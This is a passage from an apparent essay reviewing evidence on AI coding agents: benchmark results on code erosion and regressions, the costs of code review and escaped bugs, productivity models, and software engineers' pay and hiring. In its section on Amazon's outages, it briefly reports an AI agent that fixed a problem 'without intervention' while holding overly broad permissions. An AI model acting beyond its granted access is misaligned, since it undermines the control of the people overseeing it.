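Two benchmarks follow agents through longer sequences of changes. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 36 problems divided into 196 steps. The agent chooses the design, starts each step with only the code it left behind, and never sees the tests. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files. In later steps, the tool must handle JavaScript and C++, match patterns in the structure of the code, fix what it finds, and finally support Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds Python's rules into every part of the tool has to rewrite much of it later.

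GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models, but its program passed every test on only 14.8% of the steps. No model completed a whole problem. The tests include unusual cases that the agent has to work out for itself. When only behavior that the instructions stated or showed is counted, GPT-5.5 succeeded on about two-thirds of the steps.

Old mistakes caused many of the failures. In 55 of the 196 steps, GPT-5.5 passed every test of the new feature, but in 26 of those 55 the program still failed a test from an earlier step. A team that ran its old tests after every change would have caught these failures, so they are stronger evidence against skipping tests than against skipping code review.

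Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the code itself changed. Their measure of "erosion" is the share of a program's complexity that is in overcomplicated functions, meaning those with more than 10 paths. A function's complexity is its number of paths multiplied by the square root of its length in lines. Suppose a program has one function with 25 paths, 100 lines and a complexity of 250, and ten functions that each have 4 paths, 25 lines and a complexity of 20. Only the first function is overcomplicated, so erosion is 250 out of 450, or 56%.

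Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and averaged 68% in their code, compared with 34% in 473 open-source Python projects. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps, partly by writing out the same two cases for each of seven options. The average cost of a step more than doubled between the start and end of a problem, though GPT-5.5 still averaged only $1.51 a step.

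The comparison with human projects is rough. Agents' code eroded five times as fast per step, but each agent step added a whole feature to a young program, while each human step was a single commit, which may change only a few lines of a mature program. The human projects also had people maintaining them, and nobody told the agents to clean up their code.

When the researchers asked for tidier code, they got it, but it didn't work any better. Given a list of bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5 wrote code with 58% less erosion, but the share of steps after which all tests passed fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. The drop was 11 steps, so part of it may be chance. Across the models, the code still tended to get worse from step to step. Erosion may therefore be more a sign of hasty work than a cause of failure, at least in programs of this size.

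*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks drawn from real projects. Each task starts from an old version of a project and ends at a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits away. One agent reads the tests that the old version fails and writes up to five requirements at a time. A second agent changes the code to meet them, and the two repeat this for up to 20 rounds.

Most of the 20 models avoided regressions in fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Only two, both Claude Opus models, avoided them in more than half. A small failure rate per round can produce these results. A model that breaks something in 7% of rounds has about a one in four chance of getting through 20 rounds without breaking anything. An owner who judged that model by a single change would see it succeed 93% of the time.

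These regressions are failures of tests that used to pass, so a company that runs its tests will see them all. It then has to pay for the repairs, but only the price of an agent's work. Its tests won't catch failures in behavior they don't cover, and the benchmark can't count those failures either.

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' code with the human version on the problems that the models solved. For 15 of the 20 models, the agents' code scored better than the human version on a tool that checks naming, line length and other conventions. For all 20, it scored worse on a maintainability index that includes the number of paths through the code. A quick look or an automatic style check could therefore make agents' code look better than it is.

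*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) is, despite its title, a plan for a study comparing agents and people directly, and it contains no results. The researchers will have three models redo fixes that people made before 2021 in established open-source projects, then use analysis tools to track technical debt from release to release. They expect the debt to grow faster in the agents' versions. The models may have memorized some of the original fixes, which could make the agents look better than they are.

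### Code that nobody knows

Reviewers learn a codebase by checking other people's changes to it. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026), a position paper without new data, nevertheless argues that companies should stop requiring human review. Developers at large organizations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on it, which comes to $25,000 to $37,000 a year for an engineer at $120 an hour. Agents also write code faster than people can read it, so Monperrus expects reviewers to end up approving whatever looks right and passes its tests. Monperrus proposes that other agents do the reviewing and that people step in for risky changes, new architecture, and regulated code.

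This argument is partly convincing, since Monperrus cites research at Microsoft in which human reviewers rarely caught deep errors of logic. But in the same research, the main benefits of review were better maintainability and shared knowledge. Tests protect neither, so a company that drops human review loses those benefits.

Monperrus replies that agents can explain every change on request and keep the documentation up to date, more reliably than a busy colleague. Agents can probably explain what the code does, but by Naur's argument they are less reliable on the reasons behind it. Monperrus accepts that teams would lose some informal exchange of knowledge and suggests replacing it with pair programming and mentoring. Both take engineers' time, which reduces the saving.

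A company can also wait and pay engineers to understand the code later. Herbold uses a study in which reviewers needed 60 to 90 minutes for 200 to 400 lines, or roughly 240 lines an hour. At that speed, an engineer could read a 6,000-line component in 25 hours, for $3,000. Reading all million lines that Lopopolo's team produced would take about 4,200 hours and cost $500,000. If the company only ever needs to understand a few components, it saves a lot by waiting to have each one read until it needs to understand it.

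In an emergency, 25 hours is far too long to spend reading 6,000 lines of code. Herbold's simulation puts an hour of downtime for a large company's critical system at $300,000. An agent can read the same lines in minutes and will often find the fault, but the outage gets expensive when the agent is wrong and nobody knows the code well enough to notice.

StrongDM bans its engineers from reading code, so it has accepted this risk in software that controls access to its customers' systems. Suppose a customer reports that a dismissed employee can still open its files. StrongDM's engineers would know what the scenarios require, but they would have to ask an agent how the employee got in, because they have never seen the code.

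The agent would often find the mistake, and the team could add a scenario to stop it from happening again. That might be quicker than waiting for the one engineer who remembers the code. But if the scenarios and the code share a misunderstanding about dismissed employees, the agent could report that everything works as intended. The engineers would then have to work out what went wrong from the customer's complaint and unfamiliar code.

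### Bugs that reach users

Security holes are hard to find with tests because tests usually check that the program does what it should, while a hole is something extra that the program allows. For example, a test that checks whether customers can open their own orders will pass even if they can also open other people's.

The cost of a bug depends on where it ends up, and Herbold had to assume figures for this in the simulation of mixed teams:

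| Bug that reaches users | Small web application | Large company's system | Safety-critical system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | $100 | $150 | $250 |
| Major | $25,000 | $300,000 | $7 million |
| Security | $48,000 | $1 million | $120 million |

The major-bug figures in the first two columns are estimates of what one hour of downtime costs. The $120 million is roughly what the 2017 WannaCry attack cost Britain's National Health Service.

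These assumptions are the main reason escaped bugs cost more than labor in the simulation. They are also high, because Herbold charges for every escaped security bug as if attackers had used it, and many holes go unnoticed for years. But automated checking looks worthwhile even on much lower figures. Herbold assumes that a mid-range agent introduces a bug in 5% of features and that 7% of bugs are security holes. For a small web application, the expected loss from those holes is $168 per feature. An AI security audit costs about $9 per feature and catches 83% of the holes, which prevents $139 of that loss. If attackers found only one hole in ten, the audit would still prevent $14 of losses, more than it costs.

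In the simulation, agents carry out these reviews and audits without human supervision, so the results favor spending heavily on checks but give little evidence about whether a person should read the code. The cheapest teams usually released every four weeks and spent two of those weeks only on finding and fixing bugs. When the agents were capable, the people on those teams spent 88% to 90% of their coding time fixing bugs.

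Teams with agents cost less than teams of people alone in 71.6% of the scenarios that Herbold compared, and in the median case they cost about half as much. Teams with the most capable agents cost less in 98.8% of scenarios, and teams with the least capable agents in 55.6%. Raising technical debt from the lowest to the highest setting multiplied the cost per feature by 4.8.

Herbold took the rate at which debt grows from He and colleagues' study of Cursor, so that last figure isn't independent evidence that agents' debt is expensive. The model may also make agents look better than they are. Herbold assumes that capable agents introduce bugs in 3% to 5% of features, compared with 12% for a mid-level developer, but the agents' rates come from their scores on SWE-bench Verified, where some models have memorized fixes. The model also leaves out most of the cost of lost understanding, since debt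 slows down the simulated agents but not the people.

### Amazon's outages in early 2026

Some news reports in early 2026 suggested that AI-written code had caused outages at Amazon. Four serious incidents hit its retail website in one week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). During one of them, shoppers couldn't check out or see prices for about six hours. The Financial Times reported that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back months, and that someone deleted the line before a meeting about the outages.

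The Financial Times also reported a new rule at Amazon that senior engineers must approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Amazon denied introducing such a rule. But the senior vice president in charge wrote in a staff note that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established, and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site, according to a CNBC report cited by Roytburg.

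In its public response, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed the size of the outage on its own systems, which had let one team's mistake spread further than it should have.

A similar dispute had arisen over an incident in December 2025, when a tool that shows Amazon's cloud customers their costs stopped working in one region. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent fix a problem "without intervention", The Stack reported. Amazon blamed misconfigured access permissions, which it said could have caused the same trouble with any tool. It also said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. The newspaper described a second incident as well, but an Amazon spokesperson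 told GeekWire that it happened outside the cloud business.

Amazon sells AI tools, so it has an interest in clearing them of blame, and the employees who spoke to reporters remain anonymous. The deleted line suggests somebody inside the company thought AI-assisted changes were part of the problem. But none of the specific causes anyone has described is a fault in unread code. In one case an engineer trusted an agent's advice, and in the other an agent reportedly had too many permissions. Testing the code would not have prevented either. After the December incident, Amazon made peer review compulsory for access to its live systems, so it evidently thought a second person's review was worth the delay there.

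Bun's rewrite has a much clearer public record of what went wrong, but its 19 regressions got through extensive review. Neither case gives a failure rate for unreviewed agent code, and a fair comparison would also need the rate for code that engineers wrote and reviewed.

### Waiting for cheaper repairs

An owner who knows about these flaws may still be right to leave them for now, because a later model could repair them for less. Suppose a repair costs $10,000 today, and the flaw costs $300 a month in extra work. If the price of repairs halves in a year, an owner who waits that long pays $3,600 for the extra work and $5,000 for the repair. The total of $8,600 is $1,400 less than the price of repairing it now.

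But new code may come to depend on the flaw during that year. If the job doubles in size while the price halves, the repair still costs $10,000, and waiting costs $13,600. In general, with these figures,

> waiting pays if 3,600 + 10,000 × p × g < 10,000

where p is next year's price as a share of today's, and g is how many times larger the job becomes. The product of p and g has to be below 0.64. If the price halves, the job can grow by up to 28% before waiting becomes the worse choice. If the price falls to a tenth, it can grow more than sixfold.

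Agents will probably get better at repairs. In SWE-CI, newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company, and the models released in 2026 improved the most. Better models lower the price of the agent's part of the work, but an engineer may still have to decide what the code should do and approve the result. If $4,000 of the $10,000 pays for the engineer's work and doesn't get cheaper, halving the rest brings next year's repair to $7,000. Waiting then costs $10,600, more than repairing the flaw today.

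Some flaws become harder to fix faster than others. A clumsy function that nothing else uses will be no harder to fix next year, but a bad way of storing customers' addresses gets harder to replace with every new customer and every new feature that reads them. Agents could make this worse, because a team that merges ten times as many changes gives a flaw ten times as many chances to spread.

The monthly cost can also be misleading. For a security hole, $300 a month might mean a 0.6% chance each month of a $48,000 incident, or about a 7% chance over a year. A small company that could not survive that loss should repair the hole at once.

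For many other flaws, the owner can stop the spread without paying for the whole repair. For example, an automatic check could reject any new code that reads addresses in the old way. If the check costs $500 and keeps the job from growing, and the price of repairs halves in a year, an owner who waits that year pays $9,100 in total. That is less than it would cost to repair the flaw today, and much less than it would cost to let it spread.

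## From written code to software people use

Premise 3 is that an engineer's pay buys passing code and little else. If that were true, developers who write far more code with AI should deliver roughly that much more software, and engineers' pay should fall toward the price of an AI agent. Economists now have evidence on both predictions.

### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete suggests the next few lines while a developer types. Supervised agents edit files and run tests while the developer watches. Independent agents take a task, work on it alone, and return a pull request.

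The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with another who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. They used the earlier date because many developers who seem not to use AI may be using it undetected. The table gives the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a repository is a project's store of code.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Independent agents | All three |
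|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | none possible | 1.3 times |

The last column adds the three gains together. The gains come from different groups of developers, so nobody observed a single developer going from 1 to 17.3.

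Agents tend to write wordier code, which probably explains part of the increase in lines of code. Wordiness doesn't explain why 2.8 times as many commits led to only 1.3 times as many releases, since commits did not get smaller.

The figure of 1.3 for releases is probably too low as a measure of delivered software, though the study can't show by how much. A team that releases every Monday will keep doing so even if each version has five times as many new features. The researchers also had to leave out anyone who had released nothing in the 11 weeks before adoption, which was most of the sample, so they missed people whose first release came with an agent's help.

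This was not a randomized experiment, so some of the gains may have another cause, such as developers adopting a tool just as they start a busy project. To check, the researchers looked at two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on the number of commits, while developers who began using Docker, a tool for packaging software, made 23% more. Even if busy projects explained that whole increase, it is far below the 109% for supervised agents.

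The least active developers gained the most. With supervised agents, commits rose 217% in the least active quarter of developers and 62% in the most active, who had averaged about 21 a week. A well-paid engineer who codes every day is more likely to see the smaller increase. The study also covers only public code, so it misses engineers who work only on their employers' private code, probably including most well-paid engineers. GitHub's internal records suggest that the study identified about 24% of the people using independent agents in November 2025.

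### New apps that few people use

After software is released, people still have to start using it. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in several stores and added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months.

The number of new iPhone and iPad apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Android apps on Google's store recovered from 42,000 a month in January 2025 to about 60,000, and new Chrome extensions rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. Total use of the new apps did not rise in any of these stores. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from 79% to 86%.

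The researchers go a little too far in concluding that the extra apps did not help consumers, even by giving a few people something that suited them better. If new apps on Apple's store doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 a month while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number of apps with that many ratings would have risen from 10,500 to 14,000. An app that a dental practice commissions for its eight employees might also be worth thousands of dollars to the practice and never get a rating.

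Still, twice as many apps with no more total use is poor evidence that buyers lacked code. Either the additional apps were worse, or they competed for people's limited attention. We can't tell which from the study. If the apps were worse, better engineers might have helped by testing and improving them. If attention was the limit, the missing work was finding customers, and companies don't usually pay engineers for that. Premise 3 could then be nearly true of engineers even though code alone earns little.

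### Weak links

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a "weak link" model, in which software passes through a series of stages. Each stage combines the output of the previous one with further effort, such as reviewing a change or deciding what belongs in the next release. Where that effort is scarce, extra code piles up waiting for it.

How much the pile of written code matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimizing producer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Bicycle frames and wheels have an elasticity of zero, because no number of spare wheels will replace a frame. Identical screws from two brands have an infinite elasticity. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 for software, which is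 much closer to that of frames and wheels.

If the amount of code grows by a factor A while the later effort stays the same, the model gives

> growth in output = (w × A⁻³ + 1 − w)^(−1/3)

Here w is the weight of code in that stage, and the exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If the weights are equal, w is one half. Doubling the code then makes A⁻³ one eighth, the average of one eighth and 1 is 0.5625, and output rises by 21%. With unlimited code, A⁻³ is zero, the average is 0.5, and output rises by only 26%. If the elasticity were 1, doubling the code would raise output by 41%, and output could grow without limit as code increased.

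At the start, doubling the later effort also raises output by 21%, but once code is unlimited, it doubles output. In this model, abundant code makes the rest of an engineer's work more valuable, so an employer might sensibly pay more for an engineer who no longer writes any code.

Equal weights are only an illustration. The study's best fit gives a weight of about 0.75 to the output of the stage below, which raises the gain at a single stage to 43% if code doubles and 59% if code is unlimited. But five such stages separate a line of code from a release, so the next table starts from the 228% increase in lines of code from autocomplete and applies the formula five times.

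| Stage | Gain in the model | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% |
| Repositories worked on | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% |

The model predicts that even unlimited code at the start would raise releases by only about 9%. Supervised agents raised them by 20%, so if the model is roughly right, they must do more than write code. They can also summarize changes and point reviewers to what matters. The study supports this at earlier stages too, since its predictions for files, commits and pull requests were about two-thirds too low for supervised agents. Independent agents raised pull requests by more than commits, probably because they open the pull requests themselves.

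The limit can therefore change. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI already lets agents review and merge changes, and if that becomes common, more of the extra code should reach users. How much of that code works will depend on how well AI reviewers catch mistakes. In the Django experiment, they still accepted nearly half of the wrong changes.

The researchers call their model highly stylized and don't claim that it is the true one. They chose two numbers to fit five measurements of one tool from 2022, and they assumed that these numbers are the same at every stage. The model also holds effort at later stages fixed, whereas a developer who saves ten hours on writing code will probably spend some of them on review.

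In a July note, METR (2026) allows for that shift and arrives at a larger gain. METR calculates what would follow if researchers at Anthropic produced eight times as much code as before. If coding used to take half their time and the elasticity is 1, each researcher's total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. Other elasticities make little difference, as METR's interactive chart *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* shows. If code and other work are hard to swap, researchers move time out of coding, so their remaining coding hours must have sped up by more than eight times to produce that much code. This larger speedup nearly cancels the lower value of the extra code. Total output more than doubled in every model METR tried.

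The calculation assumes that lines of code are as good and as concise as they were before 2025. That is doubtful, because lines on public GitHub grew about six times as much as commits. If the real increase in coding work at Anthropic were 2.8 times, the same formula would give 1.7. That would still be a large gain for one set of tools, so the 1.3 for releases may not be the most that agents can add to a skilled person's work.

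### Share of code and share of work

In September 2026, Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), a report on the company's updated stock-market filing. In the third quarter, the average amount of code per engineer per day was more than 45 times the 2024 figure. But people still lead the development of new models, and the October version of the filing described engineers who increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line.

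The 90% figure doesn't show that engineers write less code by hand. If daily output per engineer has grown 45-fold and Claude wrote 98% of it, the remaining 2% would equal nine-tenths of an engineer's daily output in 2024. Anthropic doesn't give Claude's exact share, and the figures for share and output growth may count code differently.

The share is much lower when it measures work instead of code. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). That estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, so it could easily be too high or too low. The trend is harder to dismiss, since the company's figure for February was under 1%. If Claude keeps taking over work at anything like that pace, the gap between 90% and 26% will not protect engineers' pay for long.

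Neither percentage is a share of value. When two inputs are as hard to substitute for each other as frames and wheels, removing either destroys nearly all of the value, so either could be credited with all of it. The price an employer has to pay for an input then depends on how scarce it is. Code is becoming plentiful, but people who can tell which code is worth having are still scarce.

Epoch AI measured agents' contribution in hours. It looked at 41 core contributors to the public repository of OpenAI's Codex. For each pull request they merged, three AI models estimated how long one experienced engineer would need to make the same change without AI, and Epoch used the middle estimate. It then added up each contributor's hours for each day.

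In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the 844 contributor-days included work that would have taken a person at least 24 hours without assistance. A year earlier, the figure was 2%, or two of 101 days. About a quarter of the 2026 days included at least 12 hours of such work.

These hours are an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would not have built the same things. Take a small testing tool that is worth $500 to the team. An engineer would need 30 hours to write it by hand, at a cost of $3,600, so nobody would. With an agent it takes one hour and $20 of tokens, or $140 in all. Epoch's method would count 30 hours of work, but the team is only $360 better off. The general rule is

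> gain = the smaller of the change's benefit and its cost by hand − its cost with the agent

When AI makes a change the team would have made anyway, the gain is all the engineering time saved. If the team would have skipped the change without AI, the gain is only the benefit of the change itself, however long the work would have taken. Sumner's translation of Bun is an example of the second case.

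The estimates are also noisy. For a typical pull request, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest, so one model might estimate ten hours for a day that another put at 24. The people who build a coding agent are probably among its most skilled users, so other companies will probably have fewer such days.

### Engineers' pay

If agents were full substitutes for engineers, employers would not pay engineers much more than they pay for agents. At the rates used earlier, the median developer's pay would fall from about $93 an hour to about $10.

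Engineers' pay is a better test than hiring of whether AI-generated code is worth as much as their work. If software becomes cheap, companies may order so much more of it that they hire more engineers, even though agents do most of each job. But if agents were a perfect substitute for engineers and employers recognized this, even very high demand could not keep engineers' pay at nine times the price of agents.

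Pay has not fallen in the same way. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that advertised pay for software jobs rose 2.1% in the year to December 2025, the same as in the labor market as a whole. Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, finds that American software developers earn about $148,000 on average, slightly more than in 2021, and that their share of the population also grew between 2021 and 2025. Engineers may still be losing a little to inflation, as other workers are. In June 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab reported that advertised pay across all jobs was growing at 2.4% a year while prices rose 3.5%.

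*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, provides the main evidence on the other side. It compares occupations with heavy and light use of Anthropic's AI, across 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. Real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in the heavy-use occupations, and employment did not change detectably. The shortfall in wage growth was mostly among low earners, reaching 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter, while top earners showed no significant effect. Well-paid software engineers are among the top earners, so the paper gives little support to the idea that agents are pulling their pay down.

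Pay could still be lagging behind what agents can do, because employers rarely cut salaries and may need years to learn what agents are capable of. Agents also improved a great deal during 2026, after most of these figures end. Current pay is therefore good evidence that employers don't yet treat agents as full substitutes, but weak evidence about what they will do in 2028.

### Engineers' hiring

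Hiring is weaker than pay. Companies in the United States hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, less than half the 2022 peak of 239,000, according to *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026). The number has fallen every year since that peak. Open engineering jobs at technology companies worldwide grew 29% in 2024 and 15% in 2025, but only 2.5% in the year to November 2026.

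Indeed's figures look better because they start from a low point. Fortune (2026) reported that advertisements for software jobs rose 14% in the year to April 2026. But according to Indeed Hiring Lab, they were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level in June, while advertisements for all jobs were about level with theirs. Indeed also covers American employers of every kind, whereas Rachitsky counts openings at about 9,000 technology companies worldwide.

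Agents can't explain the whole decline, because the first widely used agents that could edit a codebase on their own appeared in early 2025, when hiring had already been falling for more than two years. Laura Ullrich, an economist at Indeed, attributes part of the slowdown to companies hiring too many people in the boom after the pandemic, with AI a more recent factor, CIO Dive reported. Overhiring fits the timing better, but it is a weaker explanation for why openings stalled in 2026, four years after the peak.

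The kind of worker companies want has changed more clearly than the number. More than 47% of the software job ads in Fortune's report mention AI, which suggests that employers want people to work with AI tools, though some of this is probably fashion, since a mention of AI is easy to add. Rachitsky also found that openings for product managers, who decide what a product should do, have grown 56% since the start of 2023, compared with 43% for engineers. Product managers' share of hiring among the main product jobs rose from 16% in 2021 to 21%. The weak-link model would predict this if code is plentiful and good decisions about what to build are scarce, although companies may have other reasons to want product managers.

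The strongest sign that AI is replacing workers is the fall in employment among the youngest. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, which include software development, fell 16% relative to less exposed ones. They used records through September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Employment of experienced workers held steady, and so did pay. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI mostly does the work itself instead of helping someone do it. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports a 20% fall in employment among young developers and a 15% rise in American software job listings, with senior and AI-related jobs leading the recovery.

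Over-hiring is a less convincing explanation here. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for company-wide shocks, so a general hiring freeze should not produce the 16%. The result also held without technology firms, where the hiring boom was largest. A correction that affected only certain young workers' jobs could still account for some of the 16%. Their data also end before the best current agents came out.

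They also disagree with Edlich and Slok about how AI affects workers. They find fewer jobs at unchanged pay, while Edlich and Slok find slower pay growth and no job losses. This may be partly because Edlich and Slok used figures for whole occupations. If a company stops hiring 23-year-olds and keeps its senior staff, total employment may barely move, and average pay may even rise.

Premise 3 describes a junior engineer's job better than a senior's. Juniors get small, well-described tasks, and somebody else decides what to build and is responsible for the release. If a junior costs $60 an hour and an agent can produce the same fixes for $10, an employer who wants only the fixes should use the agent. But a junior's salary also pays for training, and in five years the employer may need a senior engineer who can review what the agents write. A company can avoid the cost of training by hiring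 engineers trained elsewhere, as long as enough other companies keep training them.
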